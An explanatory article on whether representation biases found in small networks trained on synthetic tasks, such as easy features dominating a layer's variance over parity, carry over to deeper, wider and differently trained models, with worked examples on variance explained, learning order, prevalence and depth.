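# Whether representation biases found in small synthetic-data networks carry over to larger models and more realistic datasets

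## What a representation bias is and how it is measured

A neural network has a representation bias when it systematically represents some features of its input more strongly than others, even though it computes them equally well and they play the same role in its output. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found such biases in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Features that were easy to compute, common in the data or learned early usually accounted for most of the network's internal activity. The study left open whether the same holds for larger models and for realistic data, where features are numerous and correlate with one another. This matters because researchers who want to know what a network computes often begin with whatever makes its activity vary most, so a representation bias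 would draw their attention to some features and away from others.

### Layers, representations and features

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. A layer is a set of units, each of which holds one number, its activation. In the simplest design, a unit takes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs match the desired ones. For a given input, the activations of a layer's $n$ units form the input's representation at that layer. This representation can be pictured as a point in $n$-dimensional space, and a whole dataset as a cloud of points. The training data specify what the last layer should output but not the shape of the cloud in the layers between, which develop whatever activity produces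 the desired outputs.

Lampinen and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input $I$ that can be written as a function $f(I)$, such as the colour of an object in a picture or whether a sentence is in the past tense. Other researchers use the word for something inside the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take a feature to be a subspace of the network's activity, that is, a set of directions in it. The input-based usage fits the question here because comparing how strongly a network represents colour and shape requires definitions of colour and shape that do not depend on the network.

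Two features play the same role when the network uses them in the same way after computing them. In the simplest experiment of Lampinen and colleagues, the input is a row of 32 binary digits and the network has two outputs. One output must copy a single digit, which is easy. The other must report the parity of four other digits (whether their sum is odd), which is hard. By the penultimate layer, the last one before the output scores, the network has already done the hard part of computing parity, and both outputs need only a weighted sum of the units and a threshold. The network gets both right on inputs that were not in its training data. Yet the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance at that layer and the parity only around 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*.

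### Variance explained

Those percentages come from a linear regression that runs from the feature to the activity. Write $\phi(I)$ for the representation of input $I$ and $f(I)$ for the feature's value, both with their averages subtracted. On one set of inputs, $V$, find the weights that best predict the activation of every unit from the feature:

$$W_f=\arg\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_{I\in V}\,\lVert W f(I)-\phi(I)\rVert^2$$

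Then, on a separate set of inputs, $T$, compute the share of the variance that this prediction captures:

$$R_f^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{I\in T}\,\lVert W_f f(I)-\phi(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{I\in T}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the layer's total variance, summed over its units, and the numerator is the part that the feature's value does not explain. Neuroscientists call a regression that predicts a layer's activity from a feature an encoding model. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe generalisation to new data as the test for such models, which is the reason for the second set of inputs. A regression that fails to generalise can score below zero.

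A small example shows how unequal the shares can be without any loss of information. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be independent features, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the activity be

$$\phi = 3f_1\,u + f_2\,v + \varepsilon$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length one, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise of total variance 2 in directions perpendicular to both. The variances add up to $9+1+2=12$. A regression on $f_1$ recovers the vector $3u$ and leaves a variance of 3, so $f_1$ explains $1-3/12=75\%$. A regression on $f_2$ recovers $v$ and leaves 11, so $f_2$ explains $1-11/12$, or about 8.3%. But the activity along $u$ is always exactly 3 or $-3$, and along $v$ it is always exactly 1 or $-1$, so one can read both features without error. The output layer can make up for the smaller amplitude with a weight three times as large. Because the features are independent,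 no variance counts twice, a convenience that disappears when features correlate.

Researchers usually read a feature off a layer's activations with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict the feature from those activations. Probes for $f_1$ and $f_2$ would both score 100%, so their scores would not show the difference between the two features. Real networks give similar results. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predicted the speaker's identity from the activations of the speech model wav2vec2 with 94.5% accuracy, and the speech sound with only 70.3%, each at its best layer. They then predicted the activations from several sets of features together, leaving out one set at a time. Leaving out the speech sounds worsened the predictions more than leaving out the speaker did. They advise caution with such rankings, since a set's contribution also depends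 on how many numbers describe it.

The two features in the worked example differ in amplitude, which a purely informational measure would not detect. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call a neural response sensitive to a feature if one can infer the feature from the response, and specific to it if the feature explains much of the response's variability. They formally define specificity as the information that feature and response share, divided by the entropy of the response. In the example, each feature shares exactly one bit with the activity, so the activity is equally specific to both. A variance-based measure does distinguish the features, because variance depends on how far apart the points of the cloud lie.

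Variance explained also depends on which inputs it is computed over. Suppose a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of the inputs (its prevalence) and shifts the activity by a fixed vector of length $d$ when present. The shift then contributes a variance of $p(1-p)d^2$. This is $0.25d^2$ for a feature present in half of the inputs and $0.09d^2$ for one present in a tenth of them, even though both features shift the activity by the same distance.

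Hard features can also score low because much of a layer's variance can separate inputs that have the same answer. For example, the exclusive or of two binary inputs is true when exactly one of them is 1. A layer with four units, one for each possible pair of inputs, makes this feature trivial to read. But if the four pairs are equally frequent, the feature's value explains only a third of the layer's variance, and the other two thirds separate pairs with the same answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also ran a regression from a complete list of the relevant input patterns (16 for the parity of four digits), which can account for any function of those digits.

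"Bias" may not be the right word if part of the gap reflects a real difference in what the network has to compute. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) have some sympathy with this objection, but they reply that the differences, whatever they are called, bias the inferences researchers draw from common analyses.

### Why variance matters to other methods

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activity varies most, ordered from most variation to least. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace its use on the internal states of a language-processing network back to 1991. In the worked example, the first principal component is the direction of $f_1$. If all the noise lies along a single direction, that direction comes second and $f_2$ comes third, so a plot of the first two components would not show $f_2$.

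A layer has at most as many principal components as units, but it may store more features than that along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example, a single unit with activity $f_1-f_2$, where each feature is usually 0 and occasionally 1. A positive value signals $f_1$, a negative value signals $f_2$, and errors occur only when both are present. If the features are rare enough, a decoder with a threshold recovers nearly all the variance of both, whereas the best linear probe recovers half. A poor linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

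The common response to superposition is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers inspect those entries as candidate features. Training usually minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. Shi and colleagues point out that this weights a direction by its variance, which can differ from its effect on the model's behaviour. In the worked example, omitting $f_1$ from the dictionary would add 9 to the error, and omitting $f_2$ would add 1.

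### Representation, reliance and learning order

Many studies of large models measure reliance, which is how much the output depends on a feature, rather than variance explained. Researchers test reliance by changing the feature, either in the input or in the network's activity, and recording what happens to the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction one of their five principles, arguing that a variable may be readable from a layer without contributing to what the network does.

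Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to continue strings of nested brackets. Probes could read from the networks' activity how deeply a bracket was nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the directions the probes had found barely changed the predictions, but blocking the one connection through which a closing bracket retrieves its opening partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Other interventions suggested that the retrieval step uses the nesting information, so the removal test does not rule out every use of it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a far larger language model, Qwen3 14B. The parent category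 of a concept is often linearly readable in that model, but changes along the corresponding directions only weakly control the words it predicts.

A feature can also explain little of the variance and still determine an output. In the worked example, an output that gives the value of $f_2$ depends on it entirely, although $f_2$ explains only 8.3% of the variance. The small amplitude of $f_2$ also makes that output easier to disturb, because changing $f_2$ from $+1$ to $-1$ takes a shift of length 2, compared with 6 for $f_1$. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted their network's activity along each feature's direction, they likewise found that smaller shifts were enough to flip its answer about parity.

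A network's input-output behaviour does not determine the amplitudes. In a network without nonlinear functions, tripling the activity along $v$ and dividing the weights that read it by three leaves every output the same but raises the share of $f_2$ from 8.3% to 45%. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, and different functions with the same representation. In networks that tolerate noise in their weights, representations can vary much less without changing the function. If a bias recurs across many training runs, its explanation has to include how training selects among solutions with the same outputs.

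Learning order, meaning how early in training a network learns each feature, is one of the things that affect representation, but the features learned first are not always the ones represented most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNets, which are image networks with connections that skip over layers, to classify the colour, texture and shape of synthetic objects. The networks learned colour first and shape last, but shape explained the most variance in their representations.

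### Four claims about carrying over

Joshi and colleagues urge interpretability researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating and under what conditions a conclusion transfers. For representation biases, this means splitting "carrying over" into four claims, about the bias's existence, direction, size and cause.

The existence claim is that large models also represent some features more strongly than others, even when they compute those features equally well and use them in the same way. These two conditions are hard to establish in a realistic task. In an artificial task, the experimenter gives every feature its own output. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has outputs for kinds of animals and objects but none for colour or shape. If colour explains more of the variance in its internal activity than shape does, the reason may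 be that colour is more useful for classifying the photographs.

Networks that are larger or trained on more realistic data could have a bias that favours different features from those that small networks favour. The direction of the bias carries over if simple, common and early-learned features are favoured again, but the ResNets above are already a counterexample for simple and early-learned features.

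Raw percentages are not directly comparable across models, because a feature's share falls as other features are added. Adding 100 independent features of amplitude 1 to the worked example lowers the shares of $f_1$ and $f_2$ from 75% and 8.3% to 8.0% and 0.9%, but the ratio between them is still nine to one. For a model with thousands of features, a ratio is more informative than a percentage, provided that the features are similar in prevalence and number of possible values.

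Lampinen and colleagues argue that most of the gap between easy and hard features arises because networks learn easy features first and because a nonlinear feature can be represented in more ways, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. A language model might favour simple features for another reason, perhaps because they are more frequent in text. Changing the training order could help distinguish these causes. Training the small network on the hard feature first narrows the gap, but the same change might have no effect on a model whose bias comes from frequency.

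## What was found in small networks on artificial tasks

Lampinen and colleagues most closely studied the network described above, in which the copied digit explains over 50% of the penultimate layer's variance and the parity about 5%. The network is small enough to retrain in many variants, and its task has a known correct solution, so they could change one possible cause of this gap at a time and check whether the gap remained.

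### The basic experiment

The network is a multi-layer perceptron, the plain design in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Its four hidden layers have 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and the variance measurements come from the last of them. The input is a row of binary digits, 32 according to the main text of the study and 64 according to its appendix. Five of them matter. Call them $A$, $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. The two outputs should report

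$$f_{\text{easy}}=A,\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

and ignore the other digits, which are noise.

Parity is hard to learn because knowing three of the four digits still gives only an even chance of guessing the answer, so the network gains nothing until it combines all four. Compared with copying, parity requires a larger network, more training steps and more examples before the network handles new inputs correctly.

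The training set held 4,096 examples, roughly one in a million of the 4.3 billion or so possible inputs of 32 binary digits. The network still reached perfect accuracy on new inputs for both features, which it could not have done by memorising the training examples. The loss, the error score that training reduces, also fell towards zero for both, so a narrow margin on parity does not explain the gap. The figures are averages over ten networks with different random starting weights. Lampinen and colleagues also found the gap at every depth and width and with every optimiser they tried, although one common training technique could reverse it.

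The input contained four identical copies of the easy feature, $A$, to match the four digits that determine the parity. This favoured $A$ by making its signal stronger from the start. With a single copy, the gap was slightly smaller but otherwise looked the same.

### How the gap grows during training

The two features are unequal even before training. A linear probe can decode the easy feature from the penultimate layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, because random weights still pass on a mixture of the inputs. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) earlier used a network with the same layer sizes but a different hard feature, the exclusive or of two digits, which a probe could not decode above chance before training.

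Once training starts, the network masters the easy feature almost at once and parity much later. One might expect the variance of the easy feature to level off at that point while parity catches up. Instead it went on growing, and it grew most while accuracy on parity was improving fastest. (The learning curves divide each measurement by the total variance at the end of training, so a rising curve means more variance in absolute terms.)

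Lampinen and colleagues attribute this growth to a cooperative pressure between the features. Their records of all 64 units in one network suggest how this pressure could arise. The units that ended up carrying the most variance about parity had carried the most about the easy feature at the start, and their easy signal grew as they took on parity. Gradient descent, the training method, changes each weight in proportion to the activity that arrives through it, so weights on strong signals change the most. Suppose learning parity doubles all the weights into a unit that has a variance of 4 from the easy feature and 0.25 from parity. Doubling the weights quadruples the variances, to 16 and 1. The ratio stays at 16 to 1, but the variance from the easy feature has grown by 12 and the variance from parity by only 0.75.

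Two other observations fit this account. Signals about other inputs also grew in the same units. When the network learned parity first, the activity related to the four parity digits grew late in a similar way, while the network was learning the easy feature. The pressure therefore seems to favour whatever the network already represents, easy or hard.

### Training the hard feature first

The easy feature might dominate the network's representations simply because the network learns it first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature alone until it converged, and only then added the easy one. For comparison, they also trained networks on the easy feature first. This gave nearly the same result as training on both together, which makes sense because the network learns the easy feature first in either case.

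Training the network on the hard feature, parity, first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance. Parity explained more when the network began to learn the easy feature, but soon explained less. Learning order therefore accounts for part of the gap in this network, and a substantial part remains unexplained.

### Several ways to represent the same answer

The rest could come from the measurement, because a regression on a hard feature's value misses activity that separates inputs with the same answer. For example, Hermann and Lampinen describe two ways to compute the exclusive or of two binary digits $X$ and $Y$ with two hidden units. One network has a unit for OR and a unit for AND, and its output subtracts AND from OR. The other has a unit active for "$X$ only" and a unit active for "$Y$ only", and its output adds them.

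| $X, Y$ | Exclusive or | Activity of OR, AND | Activity of "$X$ only", "$Y$ only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The OR/AND network's hidden layer produces the same activity for the inputs 0,1 and 1,0 but distinguishes 0,0 from 1,1. The "only" network's hidden layer produces the same activity for 0,0 and 1,1 but distinguishes 0,1 from 1,0. Each loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation, linear or nonlinear, converts one into the other. The distances between pairs of inputs in the two networks even correlate negatively, because the pair that coincides in one is the furthest apart in the other. Representations of a copied digit can vary much less. One unit may hold $A$ and another $5-3A$, but a linear transformation converts between them.

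Hermann and Lampinen found that two trained networks resembled each other much less when they had to rely on the exclusive-or (XOR) feature than when they could use the easy feature.

These alternatives reduce the variance that a regression on the answer can explain. In the OR/AND network, each unit has a variance of $3/16$ when the four inputs are equally frequent, for a total of $3/8$. The average activity is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ when the exclusive or is 0 and $(1,0)$ when it is 1. The difference between those averages accounts for a variance of $1/8$. The answer thus explains a third of the total, as it did in the layer with one unit for each pair of inputs, but here the other two thirds separate only 0,0 from 1,1. The answer explains the same fraction in the "only" network, where the rest separates 0,1 from 1,0. If a unit holds only a copied digit, a regression on that digit explains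 all of the unit's variance.

Parity can explain even less variance. Lampinen and colleagues note that a natural intermediate step in computing parity is to add up the four digits, which gives a count from 0 to 4. The average count is 2 whether the parity is even or odd, so parity would explain none of the variance in a unit that held the count, even though that unit would do much of the parity computation.

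The regression on all 16 patterns of the four digits solves this problem because it also captures intermediate steps such as the count. Lampinen and colleagues applied it to six hard features, from the AND of the four digits to their parity. A large gap remained when the network had learned the easy and hard features together, but it vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the patterns explained slightly more than the easy feature did. Closing the gap required changing both the training order and the measurement.

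The wider measure may attribute too much variance to the hard feature. Even in an untrained network, the patterns explain more variance than the easy feature does. Some of the variance they explain after training could also come from leftover information about the digits that the network does not use to compute parity. The measure can also attribute too little variance to the hard feature, because it misses activity that mixes the four digits with noise digits.

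Both tests would be hard to repeat on a large model. Training a language model on its hard features first would mean redesigning its training. The list of patterns doubles with each added binary digit, so a feature that depends on 40 digits would need more than a trillion entries. Researchers would also have to know in advance which features the model computes. Even if a large model showed the same gap as the small network, researchers might have no practical way to check whether the causes are the same.

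### Prevalence

How often a feature occurs is easier to measure in natural data than how hard it is to compute. To test the effect of prevalence, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy features and two parities. One feature of each kind had the value 1 in 50% of the inputs, and the other in only 10%. With 32,768 training examples, the networks learned all four features perfectly, but within each kind the rare feature explained less variance than the common one. They suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features in effect receive more weight updates. If so, prevalence also affects representation by changing the order in which features are learned.

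But part of this effect comes from how variance depends on frequency. Each feature was as common in the test inputs as in the training inputs, so the factor $p(1-p)$ alone would reduce the rare feature's variance to 36% of the common one's, even if both features shifted the network's activity equally. Only a ratio below 36% would mean that the network shifts its activity less for the rare feature. Comparing the shifts directly, or using a test set in which both features are equally common, would separate the two effects.

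The distinction becomes more important in natural data, where prevalence varies far more. A feature present in one in 10,000 inputs contributes about 2,500 times less variance than a feature present in half of them that shifts the activity equally far. In a language model, measured variance could therefore differ enormously between common and rare features even if training had given them equally large shifts.

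### Four features at once

Large models compute many more than two features. To get slightly closer to that, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on 128 datasets with four features each, chosen at random from five types of varying difficulty. The more of the four features were linear, the less variance the others explained. Hard features raised the variance explained by all the simpler ones. Features of intermediate difficulty, such as exclusive or, raised the variance explained by simpler features and lowered it for features at least as hard.

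Some of this follows from the use of percentages. When a hard feature takes up little variance, the other features have a larger share even if their activity has not grown. The learning curves of the two-feature network do show real growth, but the four-feature results do not show how much each effect contributes. The results for the hardest feature are also difficult to interpret, because the datasets were small and the networks learned that feature reliably only when the other three were linear. In the other combinations, a low figure for the hardest feature may mean that the network had not learned it, rather than that the network represented it weakly.

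### Hard features and sparsity

Hard features also tend to have sparser representations, meaning that fewer units carry the information about them. To measure this, Lampinen and colleagues scaled all 64 units to the same variance and fitted a logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, to read a feature from them. They then turned the coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_{64}$ into a sparsity score:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{|c_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|c_j|}},\qquad \text{sparsity}=1-\frac{-\sum_i q_i\log q_i}{\log 64}$$

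The score is 0 if all units contribute equally and approaches 1 if a single unit dominates. Hard features scored higher than easy ones, even when the network had learned the hard ones first. In the records of individual units, only some of the units that carried the easy feature early on later acquired information about parity, and most units continued to carry more variance from the easy feature, which may explain the difference.

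However, the score rises when all the coefficients grow by the same factor, even though the units' relative contributions stay the same. With two units, for example, coefficients of 1 and 2 give $q$ values of 0.27 and 0.73, while coefficients of 3 and 6 give 0.05 and 0.95. A probe usually needs larger coefficients to read a feature that varies less. The difference in sparsity may therefore partly reflect the difference in variance, which makes it weaker evidence that hard features occupy fewer units.

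### Whether the weak feature still drives the output

A feature that explains 5% of the variance could be a by-product with no effect on the output. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by shifting the network's activity along the vector that the regression gives for each feature, which is the average difference in activity between the feature's two values. A large enough shift along the parity vector reversed the parity answer for every input without changing any answer about the easy feature. Shifts along the easy feature's vector reversed only the answers about that feature.

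The small part of the variance that parity explains is therefore enough to control the parity output. Other activity could still be involved, since a strong shift could override a nonlinear contribution that matters when nobody intervenes.

Most of the layer's activity, by contrast, cannot affect the output. The two outputs are based on two weighted sums of the 64 units, so only activity along two dimensions can change them. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) use this fact to argue against ignoring amplitude and treating all directions as equally important, which would give great weight to noise.

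### Whether "bias" is the right word

The 2025 paper provides a second reason to object to calling a real difference in computation a "bias". The difference in amplitude also has practical effects, such as on how large a disturbance it takes to change an answer. On this view, unequal representation is to be expected, and the word "bias" wrongly suggests a distortion.

Under the 2024 study's definition, the copied digit and the parity play the same role because each determines one output, which partly answers the objection. But Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is a convention. They refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves from the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Someone who counts more of the algorithm as part of a feature's role could reasonably say that parity and copying have different roles.

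The strength of the objection depends on the cause of the gap. Parity needs intermediate steps that copying does not, and it seems odd to call the variance of those steps a bias. But two networks that learned the same features in different orders can give the same answers and still divide their variance differently between those features. The task doesn't require that difference, so "bias" describes it well. The word also fits any effect of prevalence beyond what the formula $p(1-p)$ accounts for.

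Lampinen and colleagues are mainly concerned with the conclusions that researchers draw from a network's representations. One of their examples is Hermann and Lampinen's comparison of networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one. The activity of the two-feature networks closely resembled that of networks trained only on the easy feature. A researcher relying on that resemblance could easily miss that the two-feature networks also compute the hard feature.

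## Theory and experiments on deeper, wider and differently trained networks

The network in the basic experiment has four hidden layers and about 55,000 weights. Large language models have dozens of layers and billions of weights, and they learn from far more data, usually with different training methods. Each of these differences could widen the gap between easy and hard features, narrow it or reverse it. Theory describes the effect of depth most exactly, although only for a simplified kind of network.

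### Depth in a linear network

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such networks learn and found long plateaus followed by rapid improvement, much as in nonlinear networks. Suppose the network has $L$ weight matrices and its inputs are white, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable. Its task is to map certain input directions to certain output directions. Each such pairing is a mode, and its strength $s$ is the factor by which the network must multiply the signal. In the simplest case, each layer handles a mode with a single weight, so the weights must satisfy

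$$a_1a_2\cdots a_L=s$$

Many sets of weights satisfy this equation. Gradient descent changes $a_l$ at a rate equal to the output error times the product of all the other weights. Multiplying this rate by $a_l$ gives the same number in every layer, so the difference $a_l^2-a_k^2$ between any two layers stays constant when the training steps are small. If all the weights start near zero, these differences also start and stay near zero. The layers end up balanced, each with the weight $s^{1/L}$. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for whole matrices, showing that suitably aligned layers stay balanced if they start balanced.

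The signal reaches the penultimate layer after passing through $L-1$ of the $L$ matrices, so its amplitude there is $s^{(L-1)/L}$. For two modes with strengths 3 and 1, the ratio of their variances is

$$\left(\frac{3}{1}\right)^{2(L-1)/L}=9^{(L-1)/L}$$

The ratio at the penultimate layer is 3 for $L=2$ and 5.2 for $L=4$, and it approaches 9 as $L$ grows. The ratio at the output is 9 in every case. A shallow network therefore produces much of the difference after the penultimate layer, and that share shrinks toward zero as depth increases.

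This depth effect cannot explain the basic experiment's result. The copied digit and the parity have outputs of equal strength, so the formula gives a ratio of 1 at every depth. A linear network could not compute the parity anyway. The effect may matter more in large models, where some features probably change the output much more than others. These features would differ in variance even if they were equally easy to compute, and the difference would grow with depth.

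Features can also differ in how strongly they appear in the input. If a mode has variance $v_x$ in the input and $v_y$ in the desired output, a balanced network that has learned the task gives it variance $v_x^{1/L}\,v_y^{(L-1)/L}$ at the penultimate layer. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for the ratio between two modes. When two modes have equal output variance, greater depth now shrinks the gap between them. For example, if the input contains one linear feature four times, like the easy feature in the basic experiment, and another once, their variance ratio is 4 in the input, 2 at the penultimate layer for $L=2$, and 1.4 for $L=4$.

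All this assumes balanced layers. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, explain that layers stay nearly balanced throughout training if the weights start near zero. From other starting points, balance is only partial. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that unbalanced networks with two and four layers became more balanced during training, but never as balanced as networks that started balanced. Most of the improvement was relative, because the weights grew while the differences between layers did not shrink much.

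### Depth and width in trained networks

Lampinen and colleagues varied the depth, width and layer-size ratios of their multi-layer perceptron, and trained ten networks of each kind. All of them learned both features well enough to generalize to new inputs. Deeper networks had somewhat larger gaps between the easy feature and the parity, while width and layer ratios had little effect in most cases. Adding residual connections like those in ResNets did not change the pattern, although such connections may matter in image networks.

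Since the two outputs have equal strength, the larger gap in deeper networks must have a different cause from the one in the linear derivation. Learning order may be the cause. If extra layers delay parity more than copying, the network has more time to strengthen its representation of the easy feature before it learns the hard one. Repeating the depth comparison with the hard feature trained first would test this.

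Yang and colleagues provide related evidence from image networks, though they describe it as a study of "abstraction". Their networks learn about objects with two possible shapes and two possible colours. Abstraction is the cosine similarity between two directions in the representation: the one that separates the shapes among red objects and the one that separates them among blue objects. Let $s$ and $c$ be the shape and colour, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let the average representation be $s\,a+c\,b+sc\,d$, with $a$, $b$ and $d$ perpendicular. The two directions are then $2(a+d)$ and $2(a-d)$, and the abstraction is

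$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

Here $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the variance due to shape, and $\lVert d\rVert^2$ is the variance due to the product $sc$, which is the exclusive or of shape and colour. Abstraction in effect compares an easy feature with a hard one, and a value of 0.8 means that shape explains nine times as much variance as the exclusive or.

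Yang and colleagues found that, in small ResNets trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, abstraction rose from layer to layer and was higher in the last layer of deeper networks. They saw a similar rise across the layers of DINOv3, a pretrained vision model with about 300 million weights, when they showed it the same kind of pictures. However, these networks did not need to output the exclusive or. Discarding an unneeded feature is useful, so the result does not show that depth favours easy features over hard ones that play the same role.

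The choice of nonlinear function has a smaller effect. Lampinen and colleagues found slightly smaller gaps with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, than with their usual rectifier, which passes positive values and shrinks negative ones. They suggested an explanation based on earlier experiments by Alleman and colleagues, which found that tanh networks organise their representations more by the desired outputs and rectifier networks more by the inputs. In the basic experiment, the outputs for the two features have the same structure and only the inputs differ, so tanh should give a smaller gap. Yang and colleagues later derived the same contrast mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using a function that closely resembles tanh.

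### Initial weights, optimisers and dropout

Lampinen and colleagues normally set the initial weights so that signals kept about the same variance as they passed through the untrained network. Smaller initial weights gave somewhat larger gaps in favour of the easy feature. This agrees with the theory of linear networks. According to Wendin and Altafini, a linear network that starts with weights near zero learns its modes one after another, strongest first, while one that starts further from zero learns them all at once. Small initial weights thus make learning more sequential, and learning order is already known to account for part of the gap. In the small ResNets of Yang and colleagues, smaller initial weights also raised the highest abstraction that the last layer reached during training.

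Lampinen and colleagues found that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, made little difference until they added dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. With dropout and either plain gradient descent or AdaGrad, the easy feature still explained more variance, though the gap was smallest at moderate dropout rates. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and with most of the other optimisers, the gap disappeared or reversed at moderate or high rates.

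The reversal appeared only at convergence, when further training no longer changed much. When the networks were 90–95% accurate on the parity of new inputs, the easy feature still dominated under every optimiser. Developers often stop training large language models while their error is still falling, so the earlier stage of the perceptron's training may be the better comparison for such models.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested dropout in transformers trained to classify letter sequences with AdamW, a close relative of Adam. The models exceeded 99% accuracy on new inputs, and their biases stayed fairly consistent across dropout rates, even at convergence. The researchers concluded that a reversal is less likely in larger models with more complex tasks. That may be right, but the transformers differed from the perceptrons in both architecture and task, so the comparison does not show what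 prevented the reversal. Training the perceptrons on the letter sequences, or the transformers on the binary digits, would help separate the effects of architecture and task.

### Low-rank solutions

Earlier research on depth mostly measured how many directions a network uses, rather than which features occupy them. A matrix's rank is its number of independent directions, and its effective rank discounts very weak ones. According to *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), Huh and colleagues found that deep networks tend towards low-rank solutions. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) lists their study among the few on nonlinear networks, as most such results concern linear ones.

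One cause is how strengths grow during training. In the balanced linear network, a mode's current strength $w$ grows at a rate proportional to $w^{2-2/L}$ times the error. Given the same error, a mode with strength 0.01 grows 100 times more slowly than one with strength 1 if $L=2$, and 1,000 times if $L=4$. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) tested this on matrix completion, the task of filling in a table's missing entries. Many solutions fit the known entries, and deeper networks found solutions with a few large strengths and many small ones. In the derivation above, by contrast, the task fixed the strengths, and depth could change only how they were divided among the layers.

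Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, has a similar effect. A balanced mode of strength $s$ adds $L\,s^{2/L}$ to that sum. With two layers, one mode of strength 2 adds 4, the same as two modes of strength 1. With ten layers, the single mode adds 11.5 and the pair adds 20. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) uses the same reasoning to explain why, in a simplified model of a deep classifier, the penalty approaches the same amount for each direction used, whatever its strength. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) proves a corresponding bias for infinitely deep nonlinear networks and gives results suggesting that it extends to large finite depths.

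Residual connections, which transformers also have, can change the preference for low-rank solutions. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) shows that very deep linear ResNets have a preference between minimising the rank and minimising the sum of the strengths. Nonlinear ones prefer low-rank solutions only under certain training settings.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) reports experiments on natural photographs as well as handwritten digits. The networks were ResNets with an added stack of fully connected layers, trained to sort images into ten classes. The effective rank of the classes' average output scores fell as the added stack became deeper and generally rose as it became wider. Depth had a weaker effect for the photographs than for the digits.

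None of this predicts which feature will explain more variance. The basic experiment needs two directions at the penultimate layer, one for each output, and a rank-two representation can have any ratio of variance between them. A bias toward low rank could still affect the measurements by removing intermediate activity, such as the count of the four digits that determine the parity. That would reduce the variance explained by the full list of input patterns, without necessarily changing the amplitude of the parity.

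### Dominant components in image networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* that increasing either depth or width could concentrate variance in ordinary image classifiers. They trained ResNets of many depths and widths on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and compared every pair of layers within each network. In the larger networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost the same representation, a pattern called block structure. A single principal component explained most of the variance in these layers, and each layer passed it on to the next. Removing that component nearly eliminated the block structure.

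The pattern depended on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on fewer images, it appeared in narrower and shallower networks too. This is compatible with the small effect of width in the perceptrons because the two studies measured different quantities, and a component can dominate a layer without changing the ratio between two other features.

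The dominant component is also unlikely to be a simple, common feature. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces it to a small group of images with similar statistics. A rare property must shift the activity very far to dominate the variance. By the formula $p(1-p)d^2$, a property found in 1% of images must shift the activity about five times as far as one found in half of them to contribute the same variance. The dominant images also differed between training runs, and a change to the training procedure could eliminate the block structure.

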